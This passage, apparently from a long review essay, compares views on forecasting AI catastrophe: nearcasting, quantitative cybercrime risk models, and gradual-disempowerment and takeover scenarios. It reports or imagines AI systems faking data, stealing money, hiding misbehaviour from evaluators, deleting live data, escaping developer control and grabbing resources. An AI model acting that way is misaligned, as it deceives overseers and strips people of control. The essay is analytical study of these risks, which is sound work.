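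Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports them, because people improved by using better tools. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan compares many tasks to predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes practically impossible for any intelligence. The comparison is awkward because AI has noticeably improved forecasts a few days ahead, and an advantage of a few days can be very useful. Chess is a harder problem for them, because they accept that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If other kinds of work become like chess, people with AI will match AI alone only by letting it decide. The 2026 evidence is not enough to tell how many kinds of work will.

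The two groups also disagree about whether people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project thinks such control is valuable while AI is near the human level but inadequate later, just as a good password stops an ordinary thief but not the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad. Spy agencies therefore also care whether their own staff are loyal, and the AI Futures Project thinks developers of superintelligence would need to care whether their AI is loyal.

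Narayanan considers this the wrong goal. He thinks a world where AIs owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AIs were perfectly aligned, so he wants laws and politics to prevent it. He and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to help, since no one would give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly.

Companies have not always been that cautious. In July 2025 the social network X deployed an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler", and Narayanan says that many firms rushed to automate business processes with agents, some of which deleted live data. These firms are now recognising the agents' limits, as he would expect, but only after the damage. The evidence favours the AI Futures Project on whether organisations test AI properly before relying on it. Learning from accidents is good enough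 when a firm loses a database, but it would not be if an AI could stop people from correcting it.

### Speculative and distant risks

The AI Futures Project thinks the category of speculative risk is incoherent. Forecasters disagree widely about the probability of nuclear war, as they do about AI catastrophe, and someone with perfect foresight would give either one a probability of 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. Even if the category made sense, the AI Futures Project would not want governments to set speculative risks aside. In early March 2020, some people still thought a COVID pandemic was too uncertain to plan for because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread.

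The asteroid example suggests that it is more useful to ask whether we will learn if a risk is real before it can harm us than to ask whether the risk is speculative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of being possible at all and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Within three years, research will settle whether it is possible. A restriction that prevents it causes a loss of 5 units a year, or 15 in total. If the catastrophe, when possible, has a 20% chance of happening within those three years, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the restriction is worthwhile. If that chance is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is only 5 units, and it is better to wait.

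Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 10% figure as made up and add that the restriction could create new dangers. But a government has to choose even without a number, and if it waits, it is betting that it has time. New evidence can't show whether the category is a good one. The 2026 essay still improves on the category, because its test for extraordinary action includes the burdens a restriction imposes and who bears them, as well as how well anyone understands the risk.

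The last dispute is about risks that may be decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to plan beyond the world of advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project guesses that, on their view, the next stage is 50 to 100 years away, and replies that people regularly regret waiting. Its examples include antibiotic resistance, government debt and housing shortages in large cities.

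In those cases, though, people could see how the problem would develop long before it became serious. The comparison holds only if we understand AI takeover about as well. For recursive self-improvement, at least, the 2026 evidence favours preparing now. Narayanan himself takes the companies' plans for it seriously, so it is no longer beyond the horizon he and Kapoor set.

### Common ground

The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as about "75% allies". In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues from the other side of the debate published a joint statement calling for transparency and audits. According to a summary of it, they also agree that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that nobody should pursue recursive self-improvement without outside monitoring, and that AI's benefits should be spread through the economy.

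Each side can support these policies for its own reasons. If alignment is unsolved, Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to rely on outside controls, and the AI Futures Project has a reason to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project proposed a delay until 2040 in July 2026. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, which partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated control. They would still ask how governments could enforce the delay without the kind of permanent powers they object to.

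The policies favoured by people who see AI as a normal technology can appeal even to those who reject that premise. *AI is not normal technology* argues that these policies may be right because AI isn't normal, since slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if adversaries are speeding up.

### Whose interests the end state serves

Other critics focus less on whether superintelligence is possible than on who benefits from talk of it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. The group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks talk of AGI makes one possible future seem inevitable. In its view, debate then turns to how to align a superintelligence, and citizens lose the chance to ask what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

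People who treat AI as a normal technology especially distrust calculations in which a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Multiplying even a 1% chance by all the people who might ever live gives an expected loss that outweighs any present injustice. Such calculations leave out rights and dignity, which are harder to count, though they look neutral because everybody opposes extinction. They may also miss slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate against a later threat.

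Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss. The companies' profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Talking about extinction also lets them present themselves as responsible without answering for their effects on workers, elections or water supplies.

This is a plausible account of why a company might like the subject, but it fits some end-state thinkers badly. MIRI wants to ban superintelligence and the AI Futures Project wants to delay it by many years, and either policy would hurt the companies' plans. A prediction can also be true even if it serves somebody's interests. The evidence about resources is mixed. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from the funder Open Philanthropy for alignment research. The AI Futures Project counters that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber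 those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

AlgorithmWatch's case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on winning that argument. The organisation assesses how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it has found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates in Germany. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic restrictions gives no reason to oppose such work. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about the harms of today's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if AI is normal, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes.

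## Modelling specific dangers a few steps ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past catastrophes to base them on. Some researchers who take catastrophe very seriously also worry about the lack of evidence, so they study chains of events that begin with current or imminent AI systems. This lets them use what people already know about today's companies, criminals and safeguards.

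### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls his version of this approach "nearcasting" and explains it in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world) as if it arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

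His reason is that too much else is uncertain, including when transformative AI will arrive, how far safety research will have come, and how seriously people will take the danger. He thinks this uncertainty may be why estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%. Holding the rest of the world fixed leaves a question that people can work on, and they can then ask how the answer would change in a different world.

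In Karnofsky's example, companies sell customer-service AIs that sometimes give false or offensive answers, and they train the behaviour away. Later, AIs do much of the work in scientific research. Some of them fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others steal money when told to trade profitably. The companies train this away too, and the number of known incidents falls. One employee takes the decline as proof of safety, but a colleague replies that the AIs may only have become better at not getting caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean.

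The assumption lets Karnofsky reason about familiar training methods and commercial pressures and identify a specific decision that a company could get wrong. Someone reasoning only from superintelligence might predict that the safeguards will fail but never ask what a company should conclude when the number of incidents falls.

But the assumption also rules out most of what a long transition could change. If transformative AI is twenty years away, it will arrive after twenty years of new laws, new training methods and reactions to earlier accidents. In this respect nearcasting is closer to end-state reasoning than it looks, because it puts a very advanced system into a world that has barely had time to respond to earlier systems. This matters much more if the system arrives in thirty years than if it arrives in three.

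Karnofsky doesn't expect the details of his story to come true. He thinks the early commercial uses of AI are in some ways harder to predict than its longer-run consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about paths and outcomes.

### How to build a risk model

A nearcast can show how a disaster might happen but not how likely it is. One way to get a probability is to ask experts directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. A reader who finds this figure much too high can't tell which part of the experts' reasoning to dispute.

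A risk model breaks the estimate into parts that people can dispute separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure they developed at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into steps, and estimates each step as it would be without AI. The analyst then picks a measure of AI ability, such as a test score, and asks experts how each step would change if criminals had an AI with that score. Finally, the analyst combines the estimates and states how uncertain the result is. The basic formula is

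expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that every step succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to trick companies into paying false invoices. Half the messages reach an employee, a fifth of those employees order the payment, and the bank fails to stop a tenth of those payments. AI then makes the messages twice as persuasive.

| | Without AI | With AI |
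|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Message reaches an employee (50%) | 500 | 500 |
| Employee orders the payment (20%, or 40% with AI) | 100 | 200 |
| Bank fails to stop it (10%) | 10 | 20 |

If each successful fraud costs $50,000, AI adds $500,000 a year to the expected harm. If the experts are unsure about the 40% and think the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, there could be 15 to 30 successful frauds with AI.

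Engineers draw such chains in two ways. One is an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever something can go right or wrong. For example, of the 1,000 attempts without AI, 500 reach nobody, 400 reach an employee who refuses, 90 lead to a payment that the bank stops, and 10 succeed.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes, which it joins with "and" and "or". A criminal gets the money if the message arrives *and* the employee pays *and* the bank misses it, which happens 1% of the time. Suppose the criminal also tries to break into the company's payment system, which works 2% of the time. The company loses money if the message *or* the break-in works, and if the two are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. Doubling the persuasion rate now raises the total to only about 4%, because the break-in is the larger danger.

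The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to combine fault trees and event trees on a large scale, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Nuclear engineers now model thousands of accident sequences this way. They can take many of their failure rates from component tests and operating records, which is much harder to do for AI.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

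SaferAI tried its method on cybercrime first, because companies and police have at least some records of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state spies stealing secrets. For each, it compares the expected yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could do every task in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best scores in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

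Murray and colleagues model ransomware attacks on small companies, in which a gang steals and encrypts a company's files and demands money. To estimate the number of attackers, they start from roughly 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assume that about 200 are gangs of around ten people, that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

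Estimating how often each gang attacks is harder, because failed attempts usually go unreported. An estimate based on working hours gives 150 attempts a year, one based on past successes gives 350, and one based on the income a gang needs to stay together gives 400. The best guess is 200, with a range of 75 to 500. About a tenth of attempts succeed and about 30% of victims pay, so the best guesses imply 2,000 attempts, 200 successful attacks and 60 ransoms a year across all the gangs.

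Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 75 attempts a year, and the high ends give 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires both estimates to be badly wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every step from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

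The estimates of AI's effect are judgments. For the small-company ransomware model, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made estimates, discussed them online and then revised them. Each expert had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Because this takes so long, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, such as a malware analyst, for the other eight models, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

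Where the human and simulated experts estimated the same model, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, sometimes 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts expected a far larger rise in total damage, in some comparisons more than ten times larger.

The AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest relative increase was for fraudulent emails, because AI can research victims and write to each one personally. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the same factor often mattered a lot in one model and hardly at all in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change.

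Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges. Suppose an analyst thinks 10 gangs is most likely, with a range of 1 to 40. A common formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, gives 13.5. If a simulated expert gives the same best guess with a range of 5 to 15, the average is 10. AI then appears to reduce the number of gangs by about a quarter, even though the best guess is the same.

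Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. They assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, so the models may overstate the damage, while the cautious simulated experts may understate it. The finding that AI helps with most kinds of attack is more believable than any of the specific estimates.

The risk models also become outdated quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Cybench was about 93% by July 2026. On one of the two tests, then, real AI had within eight months nearly matched the hypothetical future AI described in December 2025.

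Anterola and colleagues built a broader and rougher model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For example, 80 million attempts to steal passwords, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, add up to $80 billion. Their evidence of what AI can do comes from a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. No model completed all 32 until April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later did so in six of ten.

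Anterola and colleagues calculate that if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview, developers would have to cut criminals' effective access by about 98.5% to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, a threshold taken from a California law. This implies extra damage of about $67 billion a year with open access. That figure scales with the estimate of existing cybercrime, so it would be about $13 billion at the low end of the range and $133 billion at the high end. All three figures are far above $1 billion, so the conclusion holds despite a tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. It is less secure against errors in the assumed effect of AI, because the researchers chose those values to illustrate the method.

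### Models that nobody can check

Flood modellers can check their predictions against records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and the models are meant to prevent the first one. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and some of its authors, including Murray, build such models themselves.

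Even for ordinary cybercrime, the comparison is getting harder. Incident records rarely mention whether the attackers used AI, and as more attackers use it, researchers will lose the baseline that shows how much damage criminals would cause without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers could ask two groups of novice hackers to attempt one step of an attack, give AI to only one group, and compare the difference in their results with what the risk model predicted for that step.

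Most models also describe a single moment and leave out how attackers and defenders react to each other. In the fraud example, AI doubles the number of false payments from 100 to 200, and the table keeps the bank's detection rate at 90%. But if the bank's staff can stop only 90 payments a year, 110 get through, eleven times as many as before. If the bank buys better detection software and misses only 5%, 10 get through, the same number as before. A model can include such reactions, but each one requires more guessed numbers.

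More detail can therefore make a model worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that a complicated model built on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy, and they expect several simple models to be more useful than one elaborate one. A government can still choose a safeguard when models with different assumptions produce different damage estimates, as long as the same safeguard helps most in all of them. In the fraud example, halving the share of fraudulent payments the bank misses halves the losses, whether there are a thousand attempts a year or a million.

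They also worry about using AI to estimate the risks of AI. Simulated experts repeat the biases of their training data, and a more capable system might recognise what its estimates are for and distort them. The second possibility would especially trouble anyone who shares MIRI's fears about hidden goals.

### Routes that nobody thought of

The chess example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests an objection to the whole approach. People can't list the moves Stockfish will use to beat them, so they presumably can't list the routes a far more intelligent system might take. A missing route makes a risk model too optimistic. If the analyst in the fraud example hadn't thought of the break-in, the fault tree would have put the chance of a loss at 1% instead of 3%, and the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

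The modellers concede much of this. Murray and colleagues say that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. The missing scenarios matter less for ordinary criminals, who mostly reuse methods that work.

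A possible reply is to study the barriers that every route has to cross. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki first define three end states: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain real influence over the future. They then ask what would have to go wrong before each could happen, and identify six kinds of failure: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery.

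Sienicki and Sienicki write the chain forwards, from a first failure to the end state, but what the chain has to explain depends on the end state. Extinction needs more explanation than a very large disaster because people live all over the world and some might adapt. An extinction scenario therefore has to explain why nobody could stop the harm and why no group survived. Evidence for one step, such as an AI escaping its developers' control, doesn't establish the others. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of the three outcomes.

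This makes the analysis less dependent on guessing an AI's exact moves. A government can prepare to shut down data centres, for example, without knowing how an AI would get into them. The analysis also shows that MIRI's argument depends most on its premise about training, which is meant to settle whether the AI has goals of its own. The strength of the last barrier depends on whether it does, since survivors are likely after an accident but much less likely if a superintelligence is removing them on purpose because they might build a rival.

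### Steps that fail together

A long list of barriers can look safer than it is because the barriers, like Kulveit's ten assumptions, may not be independent. If each of the six has a 50% chance of failing, all six fail 1.6% of the time when the failures are independent, but 50% of the time when they all have the same cause. For example, an AI that can tell when people are testing it might pass its evaluation, and then its developers would see no need to contain it and its government would see no reason to act.

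Most current models treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues agree is a serious weakness. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five estimates to 45 with ten.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if they account for dependence between the steps. Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example of the six barriers, suppose the first fails half the time and each later one fails 90% of the time once those before it have failed. The chance that all six fail is then 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30%. The calculation is sound, but someone has to estimate the 90%. Security experts have seen many intruders get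 past one of a computer network's defences and try the next, but nobody has watched an AI defeat its developers' evaluation and then test a government's ability to respond.

### What happens to risks without numbers

Risk models may also draw attention away from whatever they can't measure. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market, so it is of little use for studying Kinder's displaced office workers. Even within cybercrime, SaferAI's models measure all harm in dollars, so if an attack on a hospital killed patients, the total would include only the economic cost.

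Modellers reply that writing down the steps is useful even before anyone adds numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six catastrophic risks entirely in words, including geopolitical conflict and a gradual loss of control. For a biological attack, it traces a path from a model with dangerous knowledge to the release of a weapon to mass casualties, so that readers can look for places to interrupt it.

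Regulators can also combine quantified safety rules with rules that don't depend on a probability. Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of accidents, but they also check that a plant can withstand certain accidents however unlikely they are. Similarly, a government could use risk models to compare kinds of fraud while forbidding some uses of AI outright.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their model to biological weapons and decided there was too little evidence to give a number. They listed the missing evidence instead of inventing it, which was the honest choice. But an official dividing a budget then has a dollar figure for cybercrime and none for engineered pandemics, and could easily treat the missing figure as zero.

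## Whether the transition decides the end state

If every path leads to the same end state, a detailed model of the next few years does little to help predict it, because the details make no lasting difference. But if early events determine which of several end states we reach, someone who reasons only from the limit is missing the main input.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether news of an early event should change a forecast of the outcome. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will agree in 2030 to inspect one another's data centres. If people have a 30% chance of keeping control of their future either way, an analyst of the end state can ignore the agreement. If the chance is 50% with the agreement and 10% without it, the outcome depends heavily on the agreement. The overall forecast is 30% in both cases, so two analysts could give the same forecast but disagree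 about whether the transition matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares's easy calls assume that the routes converge, while Kinder thinks the transition partly is the destination. Both views need a mechanism.

### Selection after a smooth transition

Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues for convergence while granting most of what optimists hope for. In his scenario, nobody can halt AI or control it globally, but the first superhuman AIs are somewhat kind. Researchers learn a lot from experiments on AIs near human level. People keep stronger AIs under control and use them to build defences against any system that tries to improve itself explosively. The main thing missing is a full solution to alignment, so nobody can safely use the most powerful AI possible.

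Arnold finds these assumptions very unrealistic, but he still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. He doubts it would take as long as 80. His guess also covers outcomes in which people upload their minds to computers without quite choosing to, or have to leave their humanity behind faster than they would like.

Arnold takes his mechanism largely from the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Without a single authority, at least one lineage of them will try to take as many resources as it can, and its copies will inherit that tendency. Arnold calls such lineages "grabby". While the solar system still has unclaimed matter and energy, everyone can grow. After that, grabby lineages grow at the expense of the others, and ordinary people are far too slow to compete.

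A hypothetical example shows why the quality of the transition matters so little here. Suppose one AI in a million is grabby, and grabby AIs leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. They would equal the rest in number after 145 generations. A transition that left a thousand times as many grabby AIs, or one in a thousand, would only halve that time, to 73 generations. For humans, with 25 years per generation, 145 generations is about 3,600 years, but for AIs that replace themselves every month, it is about 12 years.

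In the same example, if the other AIs shut down a tenth of the grabby copies in each generation, the growth factor would fall from 1.1 to 0.99, and the grabby lineages would slowly shrink. Arnold accepts that a coalition of AIs could build a permanent safeguard like this, but it would have to do so while AIs that care about anything people value are still dominant. Even a year's delay might be too long, because fast minds could go through hundreds or thousands of years of change in that time. So even in his argument for convergence, the end state depends on whether people or AIs act early enough.

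His evidence that fairly decent agents take what they want comes mostly from the history of empires. He also describes playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried to spare the native creatures, then found that the only oil was under one of their colonies. He left the colony alone, but lost a lot of time by doing so.

Human history is less one-sided than this suggests. One reader of the essay points out that the colonial empires later broke up, which may show that moral reflection overcame the urge to expand. Arnold mentions groups such as the Hutterites, who deliberately have many children and still haven't come to dominate the culture around them. These cases show that selection can take a long time to determine the outcome, but they are weaker evidence about minds that copy themselves in seconds.

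Another reader notes, as a nitpick, that a group able to defend its region of space against any attacker would survive losing the race, although it would lose the rest of the universe. The point is more important than a nitpick because the group would keep a small but safe share instead of going extinct, and nobody knows whether such a defence is possible.

### What an observer could have known in 1712

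A reader who supports "muddling through" replies to Arnold with the example of someone in 1712 who sees one of the first industrial steam engines and wants to make sure the technology turns out well. This person might foresee engines in mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet. The reader argues that any detailed plan for reaching a permanently good future would have failed, and that drastic steps towards it would probably have made things worse. The reader also fears that a safeguard powerful enough to police all future minds would begin by concentrating power in the hands of today's rulers.

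Arnold agrees that nobody could have planned the whole industrial revolution, and gives his own examples of failures, such as the invention of communism. But he thinks people can still work out limits on what is likely. For example, someone who saw the first steam train and didn't expect everything to change would have been badly wrong.

The reply is a good argument against detailed plans but a weaker one against forecasts. An observer in 1712 could have predicted that engines would one day do most of the work then done by muscle, without foreseeing aeroplanes. It would have been much harder to predict whether labourers would end up richer or poorer, and Arnold's forecast about the fate of ordinary people is more like that second prediction.

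Another reader compares people to *Homo erectus*, an early human species that died out a little over 100,000 years ago while competing with cleverer relatives. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI takes five months, five years or twenty years to overtake us, because in each case people stop making the decisions about their future and can at best hope to live as well-kept pets.

Every route may well lead to the same end state if that state is described only by who makes the decisions. But how people live could still differ from route to route. The comparison with animals doesn't establish whether people would end up more like a loved pet or an extinct species.

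### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it or any sudden jump in AI ability. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests reasonably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work at all, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

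American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. If AI replaces workers, they lose their wages and therefore their influence over what the economy produces. Competition speeds this up, because firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can write, spread and increasingly consume culture without people. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and it is now easy to get unrelated models to behave the same way.

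Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and these people can refuse to cooperate. States that get their revenue from oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less, and might be able to stop a protest before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct one another. AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which then makes them wealthier. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government instead of employers, just as it stops needing them.

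A small invented model shows how much these connections can matter. Suppose people start with full influence over all three systems and lose 1% of what remains each year. After ten years they have 90% of their influence, and after fifty years about 60%. Now suppose the yearly loss in each system also rises in proportion to losses in the other two, so that it is 2 percentage points higher when people have lost 20% of their influence over those systems and 5 points higher when they have lost half. After ten years they still have 85%, which would be hard to tell from the first case, but after fifty years they have 4%.

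If people also win back a tenth of their lost influence each year, for example through elections or strikes, their influence stops falling at about 73%. But they may need influence to win influence back. If they can no longer regain any once they have lost half, a reaction succeeds if it begins in year 20 but not if it begins in year 30. The same pressures then lead to two different end states, depending on when people react.

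Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment in the end state. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have almost no say in a much larger world. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Chin traces a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then leaves people unable to afford to survive. Chin concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen late in this chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

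The argument combines both approaches. It works through ordinary events in the transition, such as hiring decisions and tax reforms, but its extreme result also depends on a premise about the end state, that machines will be better than people at almost every role in society. If many important jobs always needed a person, workers would keep some power to bargain or refuse. Arnold also combines the two approaches, in an essay that begins with a careful transition and then turns to what competition would do in the long run.

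### One decisive event or many smaller ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the most explicit account of the two kinds of route. Kasirzadeh defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

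In the decisive case, the damage comes from one superintelligence that can reach every important system at once, and each gain in power makes the next easier. In the accumulative case, it comes from many unrelated AI systems, each harming a particular part of society. These harms then interact until society can no longer repair itself.

In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch nearly everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that distrust one another fail to cooperate and drift into war. A society without these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

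The transition matters a great deal in this scenario, because the final trigger is dangerous only in a society that earlier events have weakened. The scenario is less convincing as a route to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID showed. But COVID is better evidence that a crisis can spread quickly than that the world can't recover from it. Grey and Segerie (2025), whose textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* adopts her distinction, note that the chance of a collapse with no recovery may be extremely low. Their accumulative risks include some that don't require a collapse, such as current values becoming locked in or people becoming too dependent on AI to think for themselves.

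Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts the decline. In their scenarios, people mostly watch it happen. Real societies have often resisted disruptive technology, from the Luddites who broke looms in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička thinks the largest upheaval could come from people's expectations about advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

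The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss unrest and explain why AI-assisted policing might defeat it. The Luddites are also an awkward example because they lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Still, he identifies a real gap, because the outcome in the small model above depends on how much influence people win back and when, and neither scenario estimates this.

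Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States leaves much more to companies. He expects these differences to produce separate paths. He uses railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as one example of how an early event can fix a later outcome. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard.

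The example also supports the other side, because the war influenced which gauge Americans used, but trains would have replaced stagecoaches whatever the gauge. To show that the transition decides the end state, Jedlička would need to point to early events that change something as basic as whether people keep power. Separate national paths might do that, but only if they last. A country that kept people in charge of its army and economy could fall behind one that didn't, and then face pressure to copy it.

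### The world that superintelligent agents would enter

Both scenarios leave open what happens if someone later builds a superintelligence with goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the answer depends on what people have built by then. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that AI will develop mainly as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task. A translation service could draw on more knowledge of history, psychology and engineering than any person has and still only translate.

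One of these services would be developing new AI. Companies would automate AI research one task at a time, so the technology as a whole could improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. This process could produce independent agents with open-ended goals, but Drexler thinks they would offer little that the services didn't already provide. By the time someone built a superintelligent agent, the world would already have services with abilities at that level, including security services that could contain it.

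MIRI's argument ends with a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. In Drexler's world humanity would have superintelligent tools of its own, so it might win. His conclusion applies only to a world that has prepared well, and he accepts that the same AI services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build. Since 2019 companies have sold increasingly general agents and put some of them in charge of business processes. This doesn't refute Drexler, who expected task-focused agents, but it makes a clear gap between services and open-ended agents look less likely.

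Drexler disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how much authority people will hand over to AI. He thinks competition will push people to automate quick tactical decisions but not strategic ones, for which the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to delegate investment decisions too, and politicians to rely on AI even to tell them what the law is. Both could be right in a sense, because a minister who always follows the AI's advice still formally makes the decision but has almost no influence on it.

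### Waystations

If the transition can change the outcome, people need something to aim for before the end state. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such intermediate goals "waystations" and considers two acceptable outcomes. In "victory", people avoid losing control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they avoid losing control but give up some of those benefits.

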